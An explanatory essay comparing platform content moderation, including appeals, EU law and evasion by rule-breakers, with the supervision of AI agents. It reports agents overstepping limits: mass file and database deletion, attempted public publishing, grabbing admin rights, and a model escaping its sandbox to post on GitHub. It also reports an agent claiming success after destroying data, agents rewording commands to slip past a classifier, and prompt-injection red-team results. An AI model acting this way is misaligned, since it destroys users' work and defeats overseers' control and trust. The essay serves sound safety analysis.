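In September 2026 Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds, according to the headline of TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. That is about 466 files a second. If replacing each file cost 10 cents, a user who stopped the agent after 30 seconds would have lost about $1,400. With a limit of 10 deletions a second, the loss would have been $30.

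A different control applies to each part of the formula. Rate limits slow the agent, narrow permissions limit the damage each action can do, and automatic alarms shorten the time to detection. None of these replaces the others. At PocketOS, a single call did all the damage, so a rate limit or a faster alarm would not have helped.

Posts can also spread faster than people can review them. The 1.5 million copies of the Christchurch video arrived at an average of about 17 a second. Facebook dealt with most of them by comparing new uploads with digital fingerprints of copies it had already found, and blocked more than 1.2 million before anyone could see them. It removed about 300,000 others after they appeared. Facebook had no earlier copy to match against the original broadcast, and nobody reported it until 12 minutes after it ended. That report did not enter Facebook's fast queue for recent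 live videos because the queue then covered only reports of suicide.

Some people suggested delaying every live broadcast, as television stations sometimes do. Rosen replied that with millions of broadcasts a day, a delay wouldn't solve the problem, and that it would slow down reports from viewers. Viewers can't report a broadcast until they see it. But a delay is useful if someone can discover the mistake while it lasts, as with Railway's 48-hour delay. When an agent deletes a database, the company soon notices that its software has stopped working, while the data is still recoverable.

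Speed is a serious problem for agents, but platforms already have experience with it. The Christchurch attack showed the need to prepare controls that act immediately, since extra reviewers could not have kept up with the copies of the attack video.

### Harmless steps that add up

Reviewing actions one at a time can miss harm that comes from combining them. Reading a customer file and sending a web request are each routine, but an agent that reads the file and then sends a request may be sending private data to a stranger.

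Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that looks for this combination. Once an agent has read data, the guard requires approval for any call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list. They applied it to 2,158 recorded runs of agents working on test tasks, some of them under attack. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. The guard would have required approval in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that treated reading as safe and writing as risky. Over 1,209 harmless runs, it required approval only nine more times than the simpler rule.

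All 11 extra cases came from treating visits to web pages as a possible way for data to leak. When the researchers treated those visits as ordinary reading, the guard did no better than the simpler rule. The guard also asked for approval 1,904 times in the harmless runs, about 1.6 times per task. That would add many routine prompts, and the guard can't prevent a leak that a tired user approves.

Other harms build up over weeks. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. In the first trial, it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version, at The Wall Street Journal's offices, lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish for the machine. The console and the fish would look odd to any reviewer, but a shop can have good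 reasons for a discount, and the danger was in the total losses. A daily limit on losses would have restricted the damage without anyone having to decide which discounts were foolish.

Fraud teams have dealt with automated harm for years. *Trust & Safety in an Agentic World* (Ongchin, David and Steinauer, 2025) describes Ongchin's time fighting fraud at Uber in China, where criminal groups used automated tools to fake phone locations and whole trips. A fake trip could look exactly like a real one, but on a live map of the city the fraud appeared as clusters of cars moving in formation. The harm came from a chain of actions too fast for people to review, and it was hard to say who was responsible. Ongchin sees the same problems in AI agents.

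His remedy was to put controls at three points. Uber made accounts harder to create, looked for suspicious behaviour during a trip, and studied the full record afterwards, when it had the most information. Payment companies similarly can hold a suspicious payment before the money moves. The trust and safety profession therefore has more experience with actions than Dunn's abstract suggests, although much of it comes from fraud work rather than content review.

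The precedent is only partly encouraging. By Ongchin's account, a group of three people could make $500,000 to $1 million a month from fraud, and the cost of competing under these conditions contributed to Uber's departure from China. Uber eventually redesigned its incentives to make fraud less profitable. An operator can similarly remove the opportunity for harm, for instance by blocking an agent that reads customer files from contacting any outside address.

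### What the user authorised

Anthropic describes three cases in which its auto mode classifier stopped a coding agent used by its own staff. In the first, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In the second, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods, which are groups of programs running on shared computers. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

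Any of these actions could be legitimate, since companies do publish reports, shut down programs and appoint administrators. The classifier therefore had to compare each action with what the user had asked for. When Anthropic grades incidents, it scores how harmful an action was separately from how explicitly the user requested it. Anthropic chose these three examples of its classifier working, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how often the classifier solves it.

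Moderators often have to guess what a user meant. Bickert gives the example of someone who jokes "I'm on my way to kidnap you" before taking a friend out to dinner. Similarly, posting a friend's address can be harassment or a party invitation.

An agent's supervisor is sometimes better informed than a content moderator. The user's request is usually in the log, and the agent can ask the user what they meant, whereas a platform can't easily question the author of every ambiguous post. Authorisation is harder to establish when the action affects somebody else, since the user may not have the right to approve it.

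Clear authorisation doesn't guarantee a good result either. In another case from *AgentAbstain*, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had instructions to archive a file and then delete everything in the documents folder. It followed them literally, deleted the archive it had just made along with everything else, and reported success. A classifier that checked only for permission would have found the deletion authorised. Holding the files for a day before erasing them would have protected a user who had written the instruction badly.

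### Whom a ban can deter

A person may avoid breaking a rule because they want to keep their account, but there is little reason to expect this of a software agent. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it replied that it had "violated every principle" it was given. Live Science notes that models generate such text from patterns in their training and the conversation, so the reply is weak evidence that the agent would behave differently next time. If the agent has no memory of the incident, its next session will be unaffected by it.

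Counting strikes against a model would also make little sense. Suppose a model runs in 5,000 sessions a day and breaks a serious rule in one session out of 1,000. It would collect five strikes a day and reach seven, the number at which Facebook begins restricting posting, on the second day. A model with the same failure rate but a tenth as many sessions would take two weeks. The count mostly measures how much the model is used. A failure rate per 1,000 sessions would be more useful.

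But besides deterring offenders, a ban removes their access, and that works on software too. If an operator revokes an agent's keys, the agent can no longer use them, whatever it was trying to do. The agent may still find another key in an unrelated file, much as banned users return to platforms under new accounts.

The people behind an agent can still respond to penalties. A site could suspend an operator whose agents keep breaking its rules, or charge the operator for the damage, which would give the operator a reason to choose a safer model or narrower permissions. This works only if the site can identify the operator, which is part of Dunn's concern. A blameless user might also lose an account over an error the developer should have fixed.

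A strike is also meant to teach the rule, but when Facebook explains a rule to one user, only that user learns it. A developer who retrains a model or changes its default instructions can correct every session at once, but can also introduce a new mistake into all of them.

### Logs, simulations and retraining

Agents are in some ways easier to supervise than people. An operator can record every tool call, and researchers can apply a new rule to those records without putting anyone at risk. Waghmare and Sufi compared several approval rules this way on the same 2,158 runs. But a refusal would have changed what the agent did next, and the records can't show how.

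Simulation lets an operator see how an agent responds to a refusal or a dangerous opportunity before the agent gets access to anything real. But a single successful test proves little. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports 2,128 runs of nine models on tasks where they could do irreversible damage. Results varied from run to run, and no task led to damage every time. The number of risky tasks fell from seven in 20 to one with more capable models. In exploratory tests of the most advanced models, that task still went wrong about half the time.

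Repeating a test helps, but catching rare failures takes many repetitions. An agent that causes damage in 5 percent of runs still has a 36 percent chance of passing 20 runs in a row (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent, a tester would need about 300 runs without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to situations like the simulated ones. *No Task Fails Every Time* therefore recommends a check on every run, just before the agent makes a change permanent.

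Developers can also correct a safeguard and retest it quickly. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic examples of attacks that had got past the auto mode classifier. Anthropic revised the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo then tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. A platform that retrains thousands of moderators would struggle to measure the gains and losses as clearly.

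These advantages belong mainly to whoever runs the agent or builds its safeguards. A site that receives messages from an unknown agent can't inspect the agent's log or retrain it, but the site can restrict what a new account may do, as platforms already do for people.

### When review is worth its cost

Review pays for itself when

detection rate × chance of harm × damage > cost of review

If an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10,000 of damage, the expected loss is $10. A two-minute check by a reviewer paid $60 an hour costs $2. If reviewers catch 13.6 percent of dangerous actions, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, each check prevents $1.36 of damage on average, which is less than it costs. A reviewer who caught 89 percent, the classifier's rate in the same experiment, would prevent $8.90. Reviewers have to catch more than 20 percent for the checks to save money. Software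 can usually do the check for much less than $2, but its false alarms add a cost that this calculation leaves out.

Adding a human reviewer after the classifier is harder to justify. The classifier leaves about $1.10 of the original $10 expected loss, so a $2 review would cost more than the damage it prevented even if the reviewer were perfect. Anthropic's testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed. At that rate, the review would be worth its cost only if the possible damage were more than about $350,000.

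Being able to undo an action changes the calculation more than a modest improvement in detection does. If a tested backup reduced the damage from $10,000 to $500, the expected loss would fall from $10 to 50 cents, and a $2 review would cost more than it could save. The operator could let the action run and restore the data in the rare cases when something went wrong. A backup can't undo the leak of a customer list, so careful human review is more useful for actions that send information out.

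## Appeals and redress

Limits and reviews don't prevent every wrong decision, and the person affected may be the first to notice one. An appeal lets that person ask for a new decision. It can correct a mistake, and it can also give the person reasons and a hearing, which they may want even if the first decision was right.

Trust and safety practitioners in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) valued appeals for both purposes. They accepted that no large platform can avoid mistakes, so users need some recourse. One stressed "process legitimacy", the idea that people who disagree about the rules may still accept a decision if they think the procedure was fair. Another warned that making moderation work better and making people think better of it are often separate tasks. An appeals process can therefore correct mistakes without persuading users that it is fair, or the reverse.

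### The steps in European law

Users need to know that a platform removed their post before they can object. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (Council of the European Union, 2022) requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons by the time a restriction begins. The duty covers account bans, lost payments and reduced reach as well as removals. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the law or platform rule that the post broke, any use of software to detect the post or decide the case, and how to contest the outcome. Platforms don't owe this explanation to bulk commercial spammers or to people they can't contact.

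Under Article 20, the user then has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. If the complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, which software can't make alone. But Article 20 sets no minimum for how closely staff must look at each case. An employee who confirms a language model's recommendation on hundreds of complaints a day may become as inattentive as the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

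Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified as independent and competent. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in a very complex case. Users pay little or nothing, and a platform that loses pays the body's fees. Both sides must cooperate in good faith, but the body can't force either to accept its decision. The user can still go to court at any stage.

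The Oversight Board can order Meta to restore or remove a particular post, but it can only recommend changes to the rules. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025, according to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026). A response can be a refusal, as in the case of the AI-generated Instagram video. The Board planned to try reviewing account bans in 2026, according to Particle.news' *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Plans 2026 Pilot*.

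A right to complain is of little use if the form is too hard to complete. In October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta had made both reporting and complaining too difficult. For example, users couldn't attach a document to prove that they owned a Facebook page. The Commission has since made Meta's promised changes legally binding and given the company four months to carry them out, according to its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* (30 November 2026). Reporting illegal content will take two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). If 5 percent of users gave up at each click, 90 percent would finish a two-click report, compared with 57 percent for 11 clicks and 36 percent for 20.

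Meta will also give people who contest a decision a text box and let them attach up to three files. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, doubts that this will be enough to reverse wrongful account bans, partly because Meta apparently uses automation to handle complaints as well as to moderate posts. Martha Dimitratou, who runs the campaign group Repro Uncensored, wants Meta to explain who will examine the new evidence. She also wants the Commission to press Meta to set clear deadlines for lifting wrongful bans.

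### Winning without a review

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified outside bodies, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. It could consider about 12,400 of them and took 65 days on average to reach a decision.

| Outcome | Decisions |
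|---|---|
| Centre reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 |
| Centre reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 |
| Centre found for the user by default, without a review | 7,378 |

The centre disagreed with the platform in 59 percent of the cases it reviewed. Counting default decisions would raise the users' success rate to 88 percent, but a default decision shows only that the platform didn't supply the content within 30 days, not whether the platform was right.

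Most of these defaults concerned account bans. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible ban disputes but could review fewer than 150. It found against the platform in about 35 percent of those. Platforms sometimes told the centre that they couldn't find the content that had led to a ban. If they were more likely to supply it when the violation was obvious, 35 percent would be too low an estimate for all disputed bans.

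A default decision also gives the user little, because the platform doesn't have to restore the account. The centre hears every week from users frustrated by this. A full review may not change the outcome either. Three civil society groups disputed posts that platforms had left up. The centre sent the platforms more than 1,000 decisions on these disputes, and it knows of only a handful of cases in which they complied. For most of these users, the centre is more likely to provide reasons, or at least an official answer, than to get the mistake corrected.

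### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

People choose which moderation decisions to dispute, and they are more likely to dispute one when they think they have a good case, so the centre's 59 percent should not be read as the share of all moderation decisions that are wrong.

Suppose software blocks 1,000 actions, 100 of them wrongly. People appeal half of the wrong blocks and 5 percent of the correct ones, and the appeal body decides every case correctly.

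| | Wrong blocks | Correct blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Appeals | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| Blocks overturned | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The appeal body overturns 50 of 95 blocks, or 53 percent, although the software's error rate is 10 percent. In general,

overturn rate = e × w / (e × w + (1 − e) × c)

In this formula, e is the share of blocks that are wrong, w is the share of wrong blocks that people appeal, and c is the share of correct blocks that people appeal. Someone who knows only the overturn rate can't work out e. If people appealed 25 percent of the correct blocks instead of 5 percent, the overturn rate would fall to 18 percent even though the software hadn't changed.

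The appeal body also never sees the 50 wrong blocks that nobody appealed. Even with perfect judgment, it corrects only half of the mistakes.

The disputes at Appeals Centre Europe probably differ a great deal from ordinary moderation decisions. In more than 1,000 reviewed cases from the three civil society groups, the centre disagreed with the platform 68 percent of the time, and in cases from one of them, the Slovak group digiQ, 84 percent of the time. These groups look for posts that clearly break hate speech rules, so a random sample of everything that platforms leave up would contain far fewer violations. The centre still identified 1,714 apparent mistakes, which are useful for finding out which rules platforms apply badly.

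Making appeals harder also changes the overturn rate. *AppealMod* (2023) tested a system that added steps to ban appeals in a Reddit community to reduce moderators' workload. Moderators answered 80 percent of completed appeals under this system and 60 percent under the usual one. People with weak cases or little patience could drop out before completing the extra steps, which may explain some of the difference.

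In the example above, suppose extra steps cut appeals against wrong blocks from 50 to 30 and appeals against correct blocks from 45 to 10. Reviewers would have 40 cases instead of 95, and the overturn rate would rise to 75 percent. But 20 fewer people would have a mistake corrected. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much faster and better the reviewers handle the remaining cases.

### Whether appeals feel fair

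An appeal can also fail to make people feel fairly treated. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) describes a large online experiment on unfavourable moderation decisions. Compared with having no appeal, none of the appeal designs tested improved how fair, accountable or trustworthy people found the decision process, or how much control they felt they had.

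One reason may be that a second look at one post can't resolve everything people complained about. In their appeals, they disputed the decision, but they also objected to the aims of moderation, the use of automation, and the system's inconsistent treatment of different users. The experiment measured perceptions, though, so it doesn't show that appeals are bad at correcting mistakes.

Other research suggests that being heard does matter. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) cites a study by Ma and Kou in which YouTube creators linked fairness to having a voice in the decision. Both findings can hold if people distinguish between filling in a form and having someone consider what they wrote. Meta's new text box provides the form, so Dimitratou's question about who will read what users write is important.

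For *Contestability For Content Moderation* (2021), Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues held nine small workshops in which they asked 33 people to design a better appeals process. The participants belonged to groups that had often had trouble with moderation, including people of colour, LGBTQ+ people and artists. They mainly wanted better representation for people like them, clearer communication and more compassionate treatment. The study is too small to show what users in general want, but its participants asked for much more than a second decision on a single post.

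Vaccaro and her colleagues also describe the case of Lance Brown Eyes, a Native American man whose account Facebook suspended under its real-name rule. Facebook let him change his name back. But its software had been suspending other Native Americans with surnames such as Lone Hill, and even many successful appeals would not have changed the software. Facebook changed the process after the community took the story to the press. The appeal over Abdullah Öcalan's prison conditions went better because Facebook looked into the cause and found that its guidance was missing. Appeals improve the rules only if somebody looks for what the cases have in common.

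The Oversight Board expects language models to give users better explanations of moderation decisions, and has asked for advice on how appeals should work when such models make the decisions. Better explanations would help people decide whether to appeal. But they could also make the process seem more careful than it is, because a model can write a detailed, polite reply even when no person has reconsidered the case.

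### Blocked users and retrying agents

With AI agents, three kinds of people might want to appeal: a user whose agent can't take an action, an operator who has lost an account, and an outsider harmed by an agent.

The user usually has the least need for a formal appeal. If a classifier wrongly blocks a command, the user can often approve it or run it by hand, losing only some time. An appeal is more useful at a company whose settings prevent employees from doing either. An employee there could ask an administrator to reconsider the block, using the agent's log as evidence.

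When a coding agent's action is refused, a good retry is to propose a different action, much as a builder refused permission for a four-storey house might apply for a three-storey one. This resembles an appeal on the user's behalf, because the agent gets a reason and then another decision, but an appeal is a request to review whether the first decision was right. An agent that only rewrites the same command to get it past the classifier is evading the decision.

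In Claude Code's auto mode, a blocked agent also can't point out a fact the classifier missed, because the same classifier evaluates each attempt without receiving the agent's explanation. When repeated refusals bring in the user, the user can explain what they meant, which makes the process more like an appeal.

An agent may write a protest, as one did after Wikipedia blocked it. An objection with useful information can help correct a mistake whether it came from a person or a program. The reasons for offering a hearing apply more clearly to the operator, who may lose work or money, than to the agent.

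### Operators who lose their accounts

An operator banned by an AI company is in much the same position as a banned social network user, except that every agent running through the account may stop at once. Anthropic can ban users for repeatedly violating its usage policy, creating an account from an unsupported location or breaching its terms of service, according to its *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*. To appeal, the user must log in with the banned account and fill in a form. People banned from consumer plans for breaking the usage policy can still export their data.

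Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives figures for the first half of 2026, which the table compares with those for the previous six months. The figures cover all banned accounts, whether or not the users ran agents.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
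| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned bans as a share of all bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

The number of bans rose almost eightfold and the appeal rate barely changed, but the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, or its reviewers may have become better at recognising mistakes. The mix of banned accounts may also have changed. The published totals don't distinguish between these explanations.

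The number of wrongful bans is also very uncertain. There were at least 42,000 if the reviewers were right to restore those accounts, and about 1.2 million if 10.6 percent of all bans were wrong. But the people who appealed were probably not typical. A fraudster who opens hundreds of accounts has little reason to contest each ban, while an honest user may not know how to appeal or may switch to another provider. Anthropic could narrow the range by reviewing a random sample of bans that nobody appealed.

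European users have fewer guaranteed rights with AI agents than on Facebook. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the features of its Claude.ai service that fall within the Act. An operator whose agents work through other Anthropic services can't assume that Articles 17, 20 and 21 apply.

### People harmed by someone else's agent

When an agent cancels a computing job belonging to its user's colleague, the colleague has more to lose than the user and much less chance of appealing. The colleague may see only that the job stopped, and the log that would explain why belongs to the agent's operator. The Digital Services Act gives people who report someone else's post the right to an answer and to file a complaint, but the colleague has no equivalent way to contest what the agent did.

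Appeals also work better for wrong refusals than for wrong approvals. If a classifier blocks a harmless command, someone can let it run an hour later, but overturning the approval of a harmful command doesn't undo the harm it caused.

Even restoring a post is only a partial remedy, because it corrects the decision but can't recover the views the post would have had in the meantime. Appeals Centre Europe told Meta to put back an artistic nude by a Czech photographer, who had blurred the parts that Meta's rules require people to cover. The photographer filed the dispute in December 2025, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026.

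Once an agent has completed an action, redress means repairing the damage or paying for it. Suppose one hotel guest's agent cancels another guest's €200 room because the guests' names are similar. If the room is still free, the hotel can reinstate the booking. If it isn't, and the cheapest similar room costs €350, the second guest needs €150 on top of a refund to be no worse off. Money is a worse substitute when an agent has lost a family photograph or published someone's medical history.

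### What the law offers

The second guest would probably start with the hotel, because they have a contract with it. A contract may lead to compensation, but slowly, because the claim may have to pass through several companies. When a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, a customer left without a car could complain to the rental firm. The firm could complain to PocketOS, which had agreements with the companies that supplied the agent and the cloud storage. Software contracts often limit how much the supplier has to pay, so a company in the middle may bear most of the loss.

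Someone with no contract can sue for negligence. They generally have to prove that another party failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. Giving an agent a key to live data for a task in a test system could be careless, but an outsider would need the agent's log and settings to prove it. Courts in many countries also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, which are the most likely result of a mistaken booking or payment.

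European law makes some claims easier. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people claim compensation when a company's breach of data protection law harms them, so it may help when an agent leaks personal records. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets people claim for harm from a defect without proving that the maker was careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover data used for professional purposes, so a rental firm couldn't use it to claim for lost bookings. A defect may also be hard to prove if the agent worked as designed and its operator gave it too much access.

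The EU's AI Act mainly covers how companies develop and use AI systems, and doesn't set compensation for people those systems harm. Most of its duties apply only to systems classed as high-risk, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that an agent doesn't necessarily qualify. The EU has also postponed those duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Gardhouse and colleagues expect responsibility to be hard to assign because a model's developer, the company that builds an agent on it and the company that uses the agent each know different things about the risks. Liability for AI and its agents is an unsettled subject, on which they cite five recent or forthcoming law articles.

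A simpler rule would make the operator compensate outsiders first, then let it recover the money from a developer or supplier that was at fault. The operator decides what the agent can access and can get the logs more easily than the victim can. The rule could be harsh on a small business whose agent fails because of a developer's mistake, so the business would need insurance or a contract that lets it recover the money.

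Small claims would also need a cheap procedure, since few people will hire a lawyer over €150. The Digital Services Act's rule on fees is a useful model, because a platform that loses a dispute pays the outside body's fees, and users normally don't pay the platform's costs. The hotel guest would still need to find out whose agent cancelled the room, so the hotel would have to record which operator's agent made each request.

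## How the supervised adapt

When a platform removes their posts, some people appeal. Others change how they post so that the platform's filter won't catch them next time. If enough of them succeed, the platform revises the filter, and they change how they post again.

Facebook's engineers had drawn a diagram of this cycle by 2011. In *Facebook Immune System*, Stein, Chen and Mangla describe the software the company then used against spam, fake accounts and phishing (tricking people into revealing their passwords). In March 2011, the software was making 25 billion checks a day and up to 650,000 a second. The paper divides the cycle into four phases.

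| Phase | What happens | Who gains if it lasts longer |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | The attack runs before Facebook notices it | The attacker |
| Detect | Facebook has noticed and is preparing a response | The attacker |
| Defense | The response works | Facebook |
| Mutate | The attacker has noticed and is changing the attack | Facebook |

Facebook had to respond quickly because attacks grew. It detected one phishing attack only in the eighth hour, and until then the attackers had been using each stolen account to capture others. Stein and his co-authors therefore preferred a rough filter today to a better one tomorrow. In their example, the rough filter has a false positive rate of 2 percent and is used when an attack affects 1,000 users. The better filter has a rate of 1 percent but arrives a day later, when the attack affects 100,000. If the rates apply to those users, the rough filter produces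 20 false positives and the better one produces 1,000.

Facebook also tried to make adapting slow and expensive. It hid its responses from attackers, so a suspected phisher could still see the messages they had sent, but nobody else could. It preferred to judge messages by features that cost attackers money to change. Rewording a message is almost free, so the system gave weight to where messages came from and how recipients reacted to them.

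Many people who broke the rules meant no harm. Some sent friend requests to dozens of strangers without realising that this annoyed anyone, and explaining the problem worked well. But an explanation that helps an honest user comply can also help a spammer plan the next attempt. European law makes a similar distinction by exempting bulk commercial spam from the duty to give reasons.

### Changed spellings on Instagram

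Users can adapt without a criminal motive. Instagram once blocked searches for several hashtags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities*, examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. Users had changed the spelling of the restricted hashtags, and the new spellings grew more complex over time. Communities that used them showed 15 to 30 percent more participation and support for eating disorders.

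This doesn't prove that the restrictions made things worse, because the users who moved to the new tags may have been the most committed ones. But anyone who counted only posts under the original tags could have wrongly concluded that the restrictions had worked.

Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, analysed more than two million posts from the same kind of community and also found that the changed spellings became more common. They point out that distinctive language helps a community build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders. A spelling that began as a way around a filter can therefore also become a way to show membership.

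### When evasion pays

Someone who breaks rules for profit has a reason to continue as long as

chance of success × gain > cost

Suppose a spam message costs one cent to send and earns $20 when it gets through and finds a victim. The spammer profits if more than one message in 2,000 succeeds. If a filter stops all but one in 1,000 and each message that gets through finds a victim, the spammer still earns two cents for every cent spent. Halving the success rate or doubling the cost of sending would remove the profit.

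Stein and colleagues had this calculation in mind when they wrote that "attacks are destroyed by making them unprofitable." Deleting a fake account early, for example, reduces what an attacker can earn from it. Uber eventually redesigned the incentives that had made fake trips profitable.

The calculation is less helpful with the Instagram communities. Changing a spelling takes almost no effort, and it gave users contact with people who shared an illness or an obsession. A platform can't easily make that contact less attractive.

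### From content to behaviour

Platforms responded to easy changes in wording by looking at how accounts behaved. *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, a 2026 essay by a former member of Meta's generative AI team, recalls that early classifiers examined words and images directly and were always behind. Safety teams then found behaviour much more reliable. A classifier for misinformation might barely consider what a post claimed, and instead measure how fast and in what pattern accounts reshared it. Decisions also became easier to defend, since the platform could object to how people were spreading a post without ruling on what it said.

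*Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) separates the three kinds of evidence named in its title. One of its examples began on 11 September 2014, when a set of Twitter accounts spread news of a chemical accident in Louisiana. Officials soon established that there had been no accident, so the content was known to be false. Investigators later showed that the accounts had coordinated to imitate a local panic. The platforms and the American government took a few more years to confirm that the actor was the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran false accounts. A platform that had to identify the actor before responding would have waited years.

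Behaviour alone is often enough to justify a decision. In March 2019 Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines because the people behind them had coordinated and used fake accounts. It said it was acting on their behaviour, not their posts. Later analysis found hate speech and doctored pictures among the posts, but Facebook hadn't needed to judge any of them.

The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check such decisions. Anyone can read a post and judge it, but only the platform can see most of the pattern that connects 200 accounts. François argues that removing political material this way, especially during elections, deserves much closer scrutiny than spam filtering gets. Some people also join a deceptive campaign in good faith and may not understand what they did wrong.

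### What an agent's record adds

*Speed-Running Content Moderation* argues that AI companies have lost most of this behavioural evidence. A conversation between one person and one chatbot has no resharing to measure and no network of accounts to examine, so the company has to judge the words themselves. The essay makes an exception for account-level and platform-wide signals, such as coordinated misuse by many users.

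Unlike a chatbot, an agent also leaves a record of tool calls, including their order, their destinations and any refusals. When Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public site, the sequence showed the problem, even if the report itself was innocent. In that sense, an operator has better behavioural evidence about an agent than Facebook had about most users. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents normally receives the whole conversation, the model's written reasoning, and every tool call and result. Less than 0.1 percent of the traffic falls outside the monitor's coverage.

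Anthropic reports that at the software company Gusto, about 10 percent of sessions include at least one refusal by the auto mode classifier, so investigating every refusal would mean investigating about one session in ten. Several refusals followed by new attempts at the same result would be a more useful signal than a single refusal.

Resharing was so informative because it allowed comparisons between unrelated users, which an operator usually can't make. A developer can make them across its customers, and a site can make them across the many agents that visit it, though it sees much less of each agent.

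Behavioural evidence is also getting easier to fake. Shen, Raghunandan and colleagues, in *How to Deploy AI Agents for Safety*, write that spammers can now use AI to make every message different and to create accounts that look ordinary. Spamming therefore takes less effort. They propose an agent that investigates connections between accounts. When a reviewer flags a promotional comment, the agent looks at similar comments nearby, who wrote them and what those accounts have in common, then gives a person evidence of whether the comment came from one spammer or a group.

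### Outsiders who plant instructions

Prompt injection is text that outsiders plant where an agent will read it, to make the agent follow their instructions. Like spammers, they want to profit and can keep changing the text until it works.

Attackers can also spread the cost of an attack over many targets. Suppose an attacker spends $100 on a planted text and 10,000 agents read it. If it works on only 0.1 percent of them, it succeeds ten times, and the attack is profitable if each success is worth more than $10.

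Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test this danger with 72 scenarios, each attempted ten times. None of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode succeeded. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running with a similar automatic reviewer, 5.83 percent succeeded. But even without auto mode or permission prompts, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it means about two successes in 2,160 attempts. So although the test is good evidence that these models resisted these attacks, it is weak evidence of how much protection auto mode added.

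Zero successes also don't rule out all risk. Ten attempts at the same scenario aren't independent, so it is safer to count 72 tests than 720. If 4 percent of all similar scenarios were vulnerable, a sample of 72 would still include none of them about 5 percent of the time.

Another limitation is that the attacks were tuned against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, whereas a real attacker would tune them against the current one. On 27 August, less than three weeks after Anthropic published its result, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80 percent of the time. The findings are compatible, since a filter can stop every older attack and still fail against a new one designed to defeat it.

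A developer can pay friendly attackers to find weaknesses in a classifier so that it can fix them before criminals exploit them. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot in which Apollo inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic revised the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent on a mix of attacks Anthropic had studied and attacks it had never seen. Because the attacks were artificial, neither rate measures the classifier's performance in ordinary use.

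Apollo Research warns that giving a monitor more information, as Anthropic did, also makes it slower and more expensive, and adds text through which an outsider might influence it. A good test result will go out of date, as a spam filter does, and Apollo expects to repeat such tests when developers release new monitors or when models become riskier.

### Agents that work around a refusal

Agents also get past controls without an outsider's help. In *How we monitor internal coding agents*, OpenAI reports that its models could be "overly eager to work around restrictions" to reach a user's goal.

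The most detailed case involves a model that OpenAI had trained to keep working for long periods. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, a mid-2026 commentary by Zvi, quotes the company's account. Staff told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the instructions for the public contest it was working on asked entrants to post theirs on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox stopped them, but this one spent an hour finding a way out and posted its results on GitHub.

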